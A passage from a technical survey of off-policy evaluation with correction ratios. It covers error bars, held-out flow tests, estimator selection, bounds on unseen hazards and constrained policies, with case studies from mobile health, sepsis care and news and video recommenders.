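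| Ratio (its estimate alone) | Value function (its estimate alone) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only (20.2%) | Simulator (54.9%) | 57.1% |
| Two rounds of FORE (58.6%) | Simulator (54.9%) | 61.3% |
| Actions only (20.2%) | Exact (61.6%) | 61.6% |

The formula also helps explain why Yang and colleagues usually got better results from the ratio alone. Reweighting has an error of $\mathbb{E}_D[(\hat w-w)g]$, so adding $\hat Q$ helps only if its residuals are smaller than $g$ where the ratio is wrong. If $\hat Q$ is badly fitted, its residuals can be larger than $g$.

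In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) prove that if the product of the errors in the two functions shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, then in large logs the combined estimate is approximately normal and has the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can have. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), their counterpart for runs of fixed length, describes this as allowing fourth-root rates. With 10,000 records, the error in each function can then be around a tenth instead of a hundredth, a level flexible machine-learning models can more plausibly achieve. To keep overfitting from distorting the error bar, Kallus and Uehara fit both functions on each half of the log and apply them only to the other half (cross-fitting).

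The auditor calculates the error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the weighted residuals by $\sqrt n$. For the robot with 10,000 records, this gives the same 1.6 percentage points as before, so the 95% interval runs from about 58.4% to 64.8%. Successive records in a run depend on each other, but with an exact $\hat Q$ each residual averages zero whatever came before it, so the residuals are uncorrelated. Kallus and Uehara show that long runs give the same variance as independent transitions, provided the process's dependence on its past fades quickly enough.

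The interval assumes that the product of errors is negligible. With the simulator and the action-only ratio, the same calculation gives 54.8% to 59.4%. This interval is narrower than the correct one and doesn't contain the true value.

### CoinDICE and robust bounds

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) builds a confidence interval without the logging policy's action probabilities. It starts with equal weight on every record and lets the weights shift slightly. Each reweighted log has its own flow-balance solution and so its own estimate, and the interval runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. The weights' divergence from equal weighting is limited to $\xi/n$. Setting $\xi$ to 3.84, the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, gives 95% coverage in large logs. The calculation takes two optimizations, while the bootstrap refits the estimator on many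 resampled logs.

In tests on a small grid world and a taxi task with 2,000 states, these intervals were narrower than intervals based on importance-weighted runs and came closer to their intended coverage. Each setting was tested with 200 simulated logs. Coverage was worse on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that required neural networks, and Dai and colleagues suspect that the optimization stopped short of the solution. For Reacher, they counted an interval as correct if it contained the median estimate of many networks trained on logged data, rather than the policy's actual reward, so an error shared by all the networks would not have counted as a miss.

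The theory behind CoinDICE assumes independent or nearly independent transitions, and features rich enough to represent the value function. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, object that real logs often consist of a few runs too short to satisfy these conditions. For each state, they instead take the logged distribution of actions and next states, consider every distribution within a certain distance of it, and compute the lowest and highest values that could result. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

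A small radius accounts for sampling error, and a larger one also allows for a changed environment. Suppose that in each of the robot's states, up to 1% of the records could have had a different next state with the same action. With an action ratio of 5, each short-route transition probability could then change by up to five percentage points, and the corridor share would lie between 55.5% and 67.8%. Unlike bounds that multiply each probability by a limited factor, these bounds can assign probability to a next state that never appears in the log. But the method requires a finite number of states, all covered by the log, and the auditor has to choose the radius that allows for a future change.

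None of these intervals accounts for hidden causes of the logged actions or for gaps in coverage. An auditor who suspects either problem should report the wider ranges described earlier along with the interval.

### Testing flow balance on held-out records

A ratio fitted on one part of the log should also balance the flows in another, so the auditor can compute the flow violation, or residual, on held-out records for any test function. For the corridor indicator, the true ratio gives a residual of zero and the action-only ratio gives the shortfall calculated earlier, −0.303. With 10,000 held-out transitions, chance alone would produce residuals of only about 0.015.

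The result depends on the test functions. In their work on Bellman calibration, van der Laan and Kallus group records by their fitted weight and check whether the time assigned to each group matches its inflow. They call a ratio calibrated if it passes for every such group, and prove that

$$\sum_{s,a}\bigl|\hat d(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr| \le \frac{\text{calibration error}+\text{refinement error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

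Here $\hat d$ is the estimated occupancy. The refinement error is the error that would remain after replacing each distinct fitted weight with the best possible value. The auditor can estimate the calibration error from held-out records, but not the refinement error.

In the robot example, the action-only ratio has two values, 5 for the short route and 0 for the long one. The candidate always takes the short route, so all the time assigned to the group with weight 5 flows back into it, and the ratio is perfectly calibrated. It is still wrong by a factor of three in the corridor, because corridor and floor records have the same weight and no relabelling can separate them. The test functions should therefore include the critics recommended earlier and the indicator of every state of concern, as well as groups of similar weights.

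Van der Laan and Kallus also use calibration to repair the fitted weights. They keep the order of the weights but relearn their sizes by running FORE on the fitted weight alone. Across 12 combinations of logs and policies for simulated robots, this cut the average error in predicted reward from 2.99 to 0.71. However, it raised the error by 17% among fits with a low effective sample size. It also made the neural version of FORE less accurate at predicting reward, although its flows balanced better.

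### Predicting a past policy

Many sites have used several policies over the years. The auditor can remove one policy's records from the log, estimate that policy's visitation from the rest, and compare the estimate with the visitation counted from the removed records.

Suppose an earlier robot controller took the short route half the time. Its true corridor share was 34.8%, and a sound method should recover that figure from the logging policy's records. Success would be encouraging, but this problem is easier than the real one because the largest ratio is 4.3 instead of 15.3, and 10,000 records are equivalent to about 5,600 direct observations instead of 970. The best test uses a past policy that differs from the remaining log about as much as the candidate does. If there isn't one, the auditor should report both effective sample sizes so that readers can see how much harder the real estimate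 is.

This test can reveal hidden causes that flow checks on the same log can't. For example, a ratio fitted to the dispatcher's log would balance the log's flows perfectly. But it would predict a corridor share of 27.2% for the earlier controller, compared with the 34.8% recorded when a program chose routes regardless of the crowd. A change in the building between the two periods could cause a similar gap, so a failed test shows that something is wrong but not why.

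If the auditor adjusts the estimator until it predicts the past policy correctly, the test stops being independent. The auditor would then need a second withheld policy for the final check.

### Choosing an estimator without the answer

Each estimator has settings to choose, such as the function class, the penalties and the length of training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that people use off-policy evaluation methods to tune learning algorithms, but these methods themselves need tuning. Choosing the value function with the smallest squared residuals on held-out records doesn't work, because random variation in the next state inflates the squares, as in the derivation of DualDICE.

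LSTD-Tournament chooses among candidate value functions by testing them against one another. It multiplies each candidate's residuals by every candidate in turn, averages the products over held-out records, and selects the function whose worst average is closest to zero. This works because the true value function's residuals average zero when multiplied by any of the candidates. The guarantee requires the true function to be among the candidates, and it weakens when two candidates are nearly identical, which often happens when an auditor changes a setting slightly.

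Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, extend the idea to ratios. To score ratio $w_a$ against a competitor $w_b$, they use the logarithm of $w_a/w_b$ as the critic:

$$\Bigl|L\bigl(w_a,\log\tfrac{w_a}{w_b}\bigr)\Bigr|-\frac{1-\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\bigl(\sqrt{w_a}-\sqrt{w_b}\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

$L$ is the flow violation on held-out records, and the selected ratio is the one whose worst score is lowest. If $w_b$ is the true ratio, the violation is at least $1-\gamma$ times the KL divergence of $w_a$ from $w_b$, so a wrong $w_a$ produces a positive violation. The subtracted term limits the effect of a poor $w_b$. On the robot's short-route records alone, the action-only ratio scores 0.55 against the true ratio, whose own worst score is zero.

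The selected ratio's error is at most $C/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the best candidate's error and a sampling term, where $C$ is a constant. If every candidate is bad, the selected one will be too. Experiments with value functions illustrate this. On 220 settings from the DOPE benchmark, the tournament methods chose among 60 FQE fits, and the selected fits' average error was about 0.6 times the full range of true values across policies. Selecting by squared residuals gave a larger average error, 0.73, but 0.6 is still too large for most decisions. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that existing approaches have no principled way to determine whether the data are sufficient for a reliable estimate.

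Van der Laan and colleagues recommend first discarding ratios whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the records. This removes unstable fits and keeps the robot's true ratio, whose effective sample size is 9.7%. But in the earlier example where the old controller almost never took the short route in the corridor, the true ratio's effective sample size was only about 0.05% of the log, so the rule would discard it and keep ratios that underestimate time spent in the corridor. When the candidate differs greatly from the logging policy, a low effective sample size may be a reason to collect more data instead of choosing another ratio.

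Tournaments also require setting aside some records for validation. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) avoids this, but only for single-step decisions.

### Hazards that never appear in the log

Error bars fail completely for a hazard with no recorded cases. If $g$ is zero in every record, FQE returns zero everywhere and every residual is zero. The doubly robust estimate is then 0%, with a standard error of zero.

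The auditor can instead ask how common the hazard could be without having appeared. If its share of the log's distribution is $p$, the chance that 100,000 independent transitions contain no case is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. This drops to 5% at $p = 3.0\times10^{-5}$, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the logged share is below that. The candidate's share is the logged share multiplied by the average ratio over the hazardous pairs. If no ratio exceeds 15.26, the candidate's share is below

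$$15.26\times 3.0\times10^{-5} = 4.6\times10^{-4}.$$

A hundred robots taking 1,000 steps a day could then spend up to 46 steps a day in the hazard. To lower the limit to one step in 100,000, the auditor would need about 4.6 million hazard-free transitions from the old policy.

Without a cap on the ratio, there is no bound. The largest fitted weight is not a cap, because the hazardous pairs aren't in the log. The cap has to come from knowledge of how the hazard arises. If a person can step out in front of the robot at any corridor step on the short route, the hazard becomes more common in proportion to those steps, and 15.26 applies. If a motor can overheat only after five short routes in a row, the ratio is $5^5$, or 3,125. From the same log, we can then conclude only that the candidate spends less than 9.4% of its time with an overheated motor. The log contains about 20 sequences of five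 short routes, whereas the candidate would produce one at every step from the fifth onward.

Records from one run also aren't independent. If an entire run tends to be either hazardous or safe, the auditor should count runs instead of transitions. The 100,000 transitions come from about 10,000 runs, so the bounds become roughly ten times as large.

### Setting a limit

The people responsible for the site should agree on limits before they see the estimates. The auditor then compares each limit with the upper end of the relevant interval, which is 64.8% for the corridor. A limit of 70% leaves some room for other errors, and changing the transition probabilities by a factor of up to 1.25 raises the share only to 68.9%. A limit of 65% is just above the interval, so approval would depend on assumptions that the interval doesn't test. If the method missed a past policy's share by five points,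 the auditor shouldn't approve the candidate at the 65% limit.

If there are several hazards, the auditor can either set a limit for each or give each a severity score and limit the average score. A single limit on the average is simpler to manage, but it lets a reduction in a minor hazard offset an increase in a serious one.

If the candidate fails, the correction ratio can help to find a policy that passes. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the underlying problem as

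$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[f(w(s,a))],$$

subject to flow balance. Here $r$ is the reward, and the convex function $f$ penalizes departures from the log. In this version any policy may satisfy the balance, so solving for $w$ also chooses the policy. *COptiDICE* (2022) adds a limit on the weighted average cost. If the robot always takes the short route on the floor but only 62% of the time in the corridor, for example, its corridor share is exactly 50%.

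A policy whose estimated cost exactly equals the limit is likely to exceed it in practice. Estimates can be too high or too low, and the search favors policies whose cost is underestimated. COptiDICE therefore applies the limit to an upper estimate of the cost. It computes this estimate by shifting weight toward the records that raise the cost, much as CoinDICE computes its upper bound. The auditor should still evaluate the resulting policy on records that were not used to choose it.

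### Distance from a trusted policy

Limits only cover hazards that someone has listed. A policy trained to maximize a score can also raise it in ways its designers never intended, a problem called reward hacking. Suppose the robot's designers rewarded short routes because they wanted quick deliveries. The candidate increases the share of short routes from 20% to 100%, but it also increases the average time per step from 5.2 to 7.7 seconds.

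*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses occupancy to guard against this. It assumes that the score, or proxy, has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that a trusted policy visits. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the trusted policy, the proxy is $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an unrelated part. Under a new policy, the average of the unrelated part can't change by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the mean squared ratio between the two policies' occupancies, minus one. Therefore

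$$\text{true improvement} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Bigl(\text{proxy improvement}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

With the robot's old controller as the trusted policy, $\chi^2$, the variance of the correction ratio, is 9.3. The proxy improves by 2 standard deviations, so the bound guarantees a true improvement only if the correlation $r$ is above 0.76. In the robot's log, the route and the duration of the step are uncorrelated, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement.

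The same inequality leads to a training penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a weaker correlation keeps the new policy closer to the trusted one. Penalizing changes in action probabilities is more common, but small changes in action can lead to very different states. In the paper's experiments, the occupancy penalty improved true reward in every environment, while in some environments an action penalty was hard to tune to prevent hacking and still allow useful improvement.

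An auditor can compute $\chi^2$ from the weights used for the effective sample size, if the trusted policy produced the log. The correlation is harder to establish because it requires measurements of the true reward. A large divergence seems most useful as a reason to inspect the policy more closely, for example by listing the states whose share has grown the most and asking whether anyone intended the increase. It isn't evidence of harm, since a much better policy may also visit very different states.

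### Probes and a staged launch

The last uncertainties are usually cheaper to resolve with a few supervised runs than with more analysis. Li and colleagues give a method for planning such runs, which they call probes. They choose the probe policy that minimizes

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)},$$

where $q$ is the occupancy of the log and probes combined. This is the mean squared ratio for the combined data. The probe policy's own occupancy must satisfy flow balance, since a probe can't simply start in the middle of a corridor that it would have to drive to. In practice the method re-estimates the transitions after each batch and redesigns the next one, typically in three rounds. It estimated policy values more accurately than logs alone in a grid world, a simulated moon landing and a driving study based on real traffic logs.

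If probes make up a tenth of the robot's data, the best probe policy is the candidate itself. Using it lowers the mean squared ratio from 10.3 to 4.7, so 10,000 records are equivalent to about 2,100 direct observations instead of 970. Where the log already covers part of what the candidate does, a different policy may cover the remaining gaps more efficiently.

The launch is another test of the estimate. Before it starts, the auditor writes down the predicted share for every state of concern and how far the observed share can differ before the rollout stops. After 100 supervised runs, the observed corridor share has a standard error of about 2.0 points. The prediction has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gap of more than about five points between the two would be hard to attribute to chance. For a hazard that hasn't appeared, 6,600 hazard-free steps under the candidate policy give the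 same bound as 100,000 logged steps did, without any assumption about the largest ratio. Checking after every batch increases the chance of a false alarm, so the auditor should fix the number of checks in advance and allow for it in the threshold.

If the observed share is too high, the auditor can use flow balance to help locate the cause, comparing the start states, chosen routes and transition frequencies with the values used in the prediction. If the robot stays in the corridor 90% of the time on the short route instead of 80%, the expected share is 70.3%, and the auditor can look for what has changed there. The auditor has to keep making this comparison as the fleet grows, because a large fleet may itself crowd the corridor.

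## Use in healthcare

The healthcare evaluations discussed here all estimate average outcomes, such as survival or steps walked, and none reports how much time patients would spend in each state. Only one fits a correction ratio to patient data, and it uses the ratio only to calculate an error bar. None of the evaluations describes a deployment decision based on a visitation estimate.

A ratio could be more useful for records from mobile health than for those from intensive care. An intensive-care stay often contains only a dozen or so recorded decisions, and the doctors who made them may have acted on things the record leaves out. In mobile health, an app prompts people for weeks or months and often randomizes whether to send each prompt. When it does, the action probabilities are known and no hidden factor can have influenced the choice. The records also cover enough time for long-run shares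 of time to be meaningful.

### Activity prompts in HeartSteps

*Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (Liao, Klasnja and Murphy, 2019) analyzes the first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. The trial enrolled 44 sedentary adults for 42 days, with five decision times a day. At each decision time, if the participant was available (for instance, neither driving nor already walking), the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. The state included recent steps, location, temperature and the number of notifications in the past week, and the reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes.

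Liao and colleagues wanted to predict how policies would perform in a later, year-long study with about 2,000 decision times per person. They estimated the long-run average reward rather than a discounted sum, because even $\gamma = 0.99$ gives the 200th decision a weight of only 0.13. They looked for a constant $\bar g$ and a function $Q$ such that, on average, the reward plus the next value of $Q$ equals $\bar g$ plus the current value of $Q$. The constant is then the long-run average reward. Random variation in the next state would inflate the squared errors, so they first regressed the errors on the state and action, then minimized the squares of the fitted values.

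The variance calculation uses the correction ratio. If the noise is the same everywhere, the variance is proportional to the mean squared ratio, which also determines the effective sample size. The paper doesn't report an effective sample size, but it can be estimated roughly from the randomization. The 37 participants in the analysis had at most 7,770 decision times in total. If they had always been available, and the policies hadn't changed the participants' states, these would be equivalent to about 4,700 direct observations of a policy that always sends a suggestion and 3,100 of one that never does.

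A policy that sends suggestions only at home or work had an estimated average of 3.155, compared with 3.127 for always sending and 2.962 for never sending. This corresponds to about a fifth more steps than never sending, but the 95% interval runs from 2% fewer to 49% more. Compared with always sending, the interval runs from 15% fewer to 24% more. Rawat points out that both intervals include zero. In simulations with 25 or 40 participants, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. Liao and colleagues report no prospective test of the three policies.

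Randomizing each prompt makes both actions common in the log, but it doesn't ensure that the log covers the states a policy would lead to. If the weekly notification count consists mainly of activity suggestions, a participant who is always available receives about 21 a week in the trial, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The count would be 35 under the always-send policy and zero under the never-send policy. Apart from the first few days, when the count is still building up, the log would contain almost no such counts. The estimates for these two policies therefore depend on extrapolating with a smooth function. Sending only at home or work would give about 15 a week, which is much closer to what the log contains.

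Liao and colleagues chose the long-run average partly to capture habituation and the burden of repeated messages, but these effects are hardest to estimate in states with extreme message counts. A trial could cover such states better by varying the sending probability from week to week. Liao and colleagues could also have used the fitted ratio to estimate how often each policy leads to particular states. For example, averaging the ratio over records with a low step count on the previous day would have given an estimate of how often each policy leaves people inactive.

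Treatments in mobile-health records aren't always randomized. For example, Shi tested the Markov assumption on the records of six people with diabetes, who took the insulin doses they needed for their treatment. In *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2022) note that methods designed for a few treatment stages need many patients, so they don't suit these data. Their error bounds shrink as either the number of patients or the length of the records grows. This makes long records usable, but it doesn't remove confounding, and six people may not represent other patients.

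### Sepsis treatment in intensive care

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) show in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how little of a large hospital database can help evaluate a new policy. They used records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a learned policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They evaluated this policy with several forms of importance sampling, including doubly robust ones.

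Of the 3,855 patients in a test set, an average of only 25 had received every treatment the policy would have chosen. Gottesman and colleagues call this the effective sample size, although they count patients with nonzero weight, and the usual formula can't give a higher number. The matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. One of the estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only patients who had received no treatment were at low risk.

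An occupancy ratio would use more of these records, since a patient could contribute every interval in which the doctor's choice matched the policy's. But it would also treat patients in the same recorded state as comparable. Gottesman and colleagues assigned each patient's current measurements to one of 100 clusters, learned a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. An estimate of the share of time spent in a state means little if the definition of that state is this unstable.

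The log also had no records of the sickest patients going untreated, because doctors almost always treated them aggressively. These patients often died anyway, and learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for them. The algorithm had no evidence that minimal treatment would be worse.

#### The vasopressin study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used data from more hospitals to study the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug. It developed a rule from 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on 628 others there and 10,217 elsewhere in the United States, using hourly records for up to 120 hours. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients outside California, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%.

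Under the main estimator, self-normalized importance sampling, the rule's estimated average reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. For the 628 California patients, the interval was −48 to 129. The main text gives no effective sample size. Among 2,362 patients whom both the rule and the clinicians would have treated, only 338 started vasopressin in the hour the rule recommended. With strict whole-stay weights, only these 338 could provide evidence about starting treatment on the rule's schedule. They are about 4% of the 8,884 external patients whom the rule would have treated.

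In a separate regression, the odds of death were lower when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). The association was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used two-hour steps or weighted the reward components equally. An unrecorded factor could fully explain the association if it made both agreement with the rule and death about 1.5 times as likely.

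The study gives a partial forecast of patients' states. Until either the rule or the clinicians start vasopressin, both take the same action, so the patient's recorded hours are also the hours the rule would have produced. We can therefore learn from the log how ill patients would be when the rule starts vasopressin, unless clinicians started it earlier. The median norepinephrine dose at that moment would be 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 when clinicians started. Later hours depend on the drug's effect, so we can't read them directly from the log. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated rewards for blood pressure, lactate and organ failure separately, but not the share of hours patients would spend with dangerous values of each.

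Estimating how much time a policy will spend in each state would help with a problem that Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, found in the reward. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each reduction in norepinephrine, so repeated reductions could outweigh a death. Separate estimates of mortality and time on high doses would reveal this trade-off, which a single average hides. Murray and colleagues also object that the state included only 14 current measurements and omitted trends and antibiotic treatment. An incomplete state would also distort an occupancy ratio.

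Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule prospectively, and they say it would need randomized trials before bedside use. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is lower and starting it when that dose is higher. The trial compares deaths within 28 days. It can show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, but it doesn't test the learned rule.

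### Patients who leave before the record ends

Another problem with intensive-care records is that patients often leave because of how they are doing. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how estimates are affected when records stop early. If the chance of leaving depends only on what has already been recorded (ignorable missingness), an estimate from the recorded transitions is still valid. If it depends on the next state, which is not recorded for patients who leave (nonignorable missingness), the estimate can be biased.

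Suppose patients are either stable or critical. Under the candidate policy, a stable patient has a 0.1 chance of being critical at the next step, and a critical patient has a 0.6 chance of remaining critical. The long-run critical share is then 20%. Now suppose a fifth of the patients who are stable at the next step leave before anyone records their state. Of 1,000 transitions from the stable state, the log contains all 100 that end in the critical state but only 720 of the 900 that end in the stable one. Of 1,000 transitions from the critical state, it contains all 600 that end in the critical state but only 320 of the 400 that end in the stable one. An auditor who uses only complete transitions would estimate the two chances at 0.122 and 0.652, and the long-run critical share at 26%.

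The correction gives each complete transition a weight of $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is its chance of being recorded. Here the weight is 1.25 for transitions that end in the stable state and 1 for the others. The 720 recorded transitions that end in the stable state then count as 900, and the estimate returns to 20%.

The difficulty is estimating $\rho$, since the next state is missing for exactly the patients who left. Wang and colleagues use a shadow variable, which helps predict the next state but has no further connection with leaving once we know the current record and the next state. In the example, the current state can play this role. If the unknown weights are $x$ for transitions ending in the stable state and $y$ for the others, the weighted records must add up to the original number of patients in each group:

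$$720x+100y=1000,\qquad 320x+600y=1000.$$

The solution is $x=1.25$ and $y=1$. Without a variable of this kind, many different weights could fit the log equally well. The recorded data can't show whether a variable qualifies or whether the missingness is nonignorable, so both are medical judgments.

Wang and colleagues apply the weights to a value-based estimator and show how to use them in FQE. They also extend the analysis to marginalized importance sampling. For the correction ratio, the weighted form of flow balance is

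$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[f(s_0,a_0)]+\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\frac{o}{\rho}\,w(s,a)\bigl(\gamma f(s',a')-f(s,a)\bigr)\right]=0,$$

where $f$ is a critic and $o$ is 1 for a complete transition and 0 otherwise. On average $o/\rho$ equals one for every possible transition, so the weights restore the missing flow. When the ratio and the value function use the same linear features, the unweighted ratio estimate is identical to the value-based one, so it has the same bias and the same correction works. This extension is theoretical, and the paper's experiments test only the value-based estimator.

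In simulations with 1,000 runs of ten steps and nonignorable dropout, the unweighted estimator's 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time, compared with 94% for the weighted estimator. With 500 runs, the unweighted estimator's coverage was 90%. Its coverage fell with more data because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Wang and colleagues analyzed the first 48 hours of sepsis records from the database that Gottesman and colleagues used. About 72% of patients had incomplete records. Wang and colleagues excluded patients who died within the 48 hours and focused on early discharge, using the previous score on a scale of consciousness as the shadow variable. The weights raised the estimated value of all four evaluated policies, as expected if healthier patients leave sooner, but by at most a fifth of a standard error.

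A second test started with 4,490 complete records and removed parts of them by a known rule. The unweighted estimates were 0.57 to 0.72 below those from the complete records, and the weighted ones were within 0.09. The test was favorable to weighting because the fitted dropout model used the same four indicators as the rule that removed the data. The paper reports no effective sample size or prospective test, and describes its clinical setup as a demonstration.

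The correction estimates what would have happened if nobody's record had stopped early. Its weights suit cases where patients remain under the policy but their data stop, as when someone keeps receiving prompts but no longer wears the tracker. A hospital that wants to know how much time patients will spend critically ill on its ward should instead count discharge as a "finished" state.

### Clinician review of predicted trajectories

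No statistical test can show that a medical record contains everything relevant, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend expert review at every stage, from the definition of the states to the final policy. Clinicians can also review predicted trajectories. The auditor takes a real patient's record up to a point where the candidate policy would have acted differently, simulates the following hours with a fitted model, and shows a clinician the result alongside what actually happened. The clinician judges whether the predicted course is plausible and whether the real doctor knew something that the model doesn't include.

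Average outcomes can hint that a model is simulating impossible trajectories. In the sepsis study, survival was worth 100 points, discounted by 5% for each four-hour interval. If every patient survived and stayed for the average of 13 intervals, the value would be about 51. The fitted model gave the learned policy a value of around 70. Even with no deaths, that value would require stays about half as long. A clinician who saw simulated patients with severe sepsis leaving within a day or so would probably question the model before considering the policy.

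A ratio doesn't produce trajectories for clinicians to review, but the auditor can show them the records with the largest weights. In the sepsis study, the estimate relied on 25 patients with unusually short stays, and a clinician could judge from their charts whether these patients resemble the ones the policy is meant for.

Reviewers can't measure how common a problem is from a few cases. If a policy would harm 1% of patients, a random sample of 50 patient trajectories has a 61% chance of including none of those patients, even if the simulation is accurate. Reviewers should therefore add cases chosen for their risk, such as the sickest patients and those for whom the model predicts the greatest improvement over the care they received.

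## Use in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses what to show a user next, such as a video, a song or a news story. Its logs hold far more decisions than a hospital's, and the platform can often randomize some of them. The state is harder to define because the logs record what users clicked, not what they wanted. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that summarizes each user's history as a list of numbers, updated as new events arrive. A much coarser state might record only whether a user is engaged or losing interest.

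Suppose a news app shows either a sensational or an informative story at each visit.

| User's state | Story shown | Chance of a click | Chance of being engaged at the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Sensational | 50% | 70% |
| Engaged | Informative | 40% | 90% |
| Drifting | Sensational | 20% | 10% |
| Drifting | Informative | 10% | 30% |

The old policy picks each kind of story half the time. In the long run, its users are engaged on half their visits and click 30% of the time. The candidate policy always shows the sensational story.

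Much of the recommendation literature evaluates such a policy as a contextual bandit, which assumes that earlier recommendations don't affect the user's current state. A bandit method averages over the logged states and predicts a click rate of 35%. But under the candidate policy the engaged share $e$ solves $e = 0.7e + 0.1(1-e)$, so it falls to 25% and the click rate falls to 27.5%. The bandit method therefore predicts a gain of five points, when the policy actually loses 2.5. Weighting the logged clicks by the correction ratios, which are 1 for a sensational story shown to an engaged user and 3 for one shown to a drifting user, gives the correct click rate.

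### Two meanings of "marginalized"

An auditor who searches the recommender literature for marginalized importance sampling will often find a different method with nearly the same name. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) proposes a marginalized estimator for single-step choices among very many items. In its simplest form, it groups the items into categories and weights each record by the probability that the new policy picks the recorded item's category, divided by the probability that the logging policy picks it in the same context. State correction instead weights each record by how often the new policy visits the recorded state, divided by how often the logging policy visits it.

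$$w_{\text{category}}(s,c)=\frac{\sum_{a\in c}\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a\in c}\mu(a\mid s)},\qquad w_{\text{state}}(s)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{D}(s)}.$$

The category weight sums over the items in category $c$ and keeps the logged distribution of states, whereas the state ratio sums over all the histories that lead to a state. If the old policy recommended a certain song once in 1,000 times but its genre once in five, a candidate policy that always recommends the song has an item weight of 1,000 and a genre weight of only 5. In the news example, the two kinds of story are already categories, and their weights of 2 and 0 give the same wrong estimate of 35%.

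The category weight is unbiased only if the category captures an item's whole effect on the reward. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, consider this unrealistic and add a reward model to weaken the condition. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) replaces hand-made categories with features taken from inside a trained reward model. An auditor could also use categories instead of items in a state-action ratio, but the category would then also have to capture the item's effect on the user's next state. For example, genre would not be enough if two songs of the same genre earned the same number of likes but only one led listeners to a new artist.

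### State correction in training

Chen and colleagues trained a recommender with a policy gradient, a method that makes each logged recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. They write the correct weight for a record at step $t$ as

$$\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s_t)}{d_t^{\mu}(s_t)}\times\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\times\prod_{t'>t}\frac{\pi(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})}{\mu(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})},$$

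and then keep only the middle factor, because the full product varies too much. As Rawat notes, this leaves visitation uncorrected, so YouTube's method is not an example of state correction in use, although its derivation includes the state ratio.

In a live test, adding the action ratio raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% and had no significant effect on viewing time. It also nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the top ranks. A further correction, for showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. Neither arm of these tests corrected for visitation, so the tests did not measure the effect of that correction. Rewards covered only the following 4 to 10 hours, too short for training to capture slow changes in a user's habits. The model was one of many that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations. An auditor would need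 the action probabilities of the whole system, because those determine which states users reach.

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, train a music recommender on Yambda-5B, a large public dataset. The state is the user's entire history, including tracks the user searched for, and a session is an unbroken series of recommended tracks. They say the difference in state visitation can't be computed in practice, and they process whole sessions at once rather than sampling states separately.

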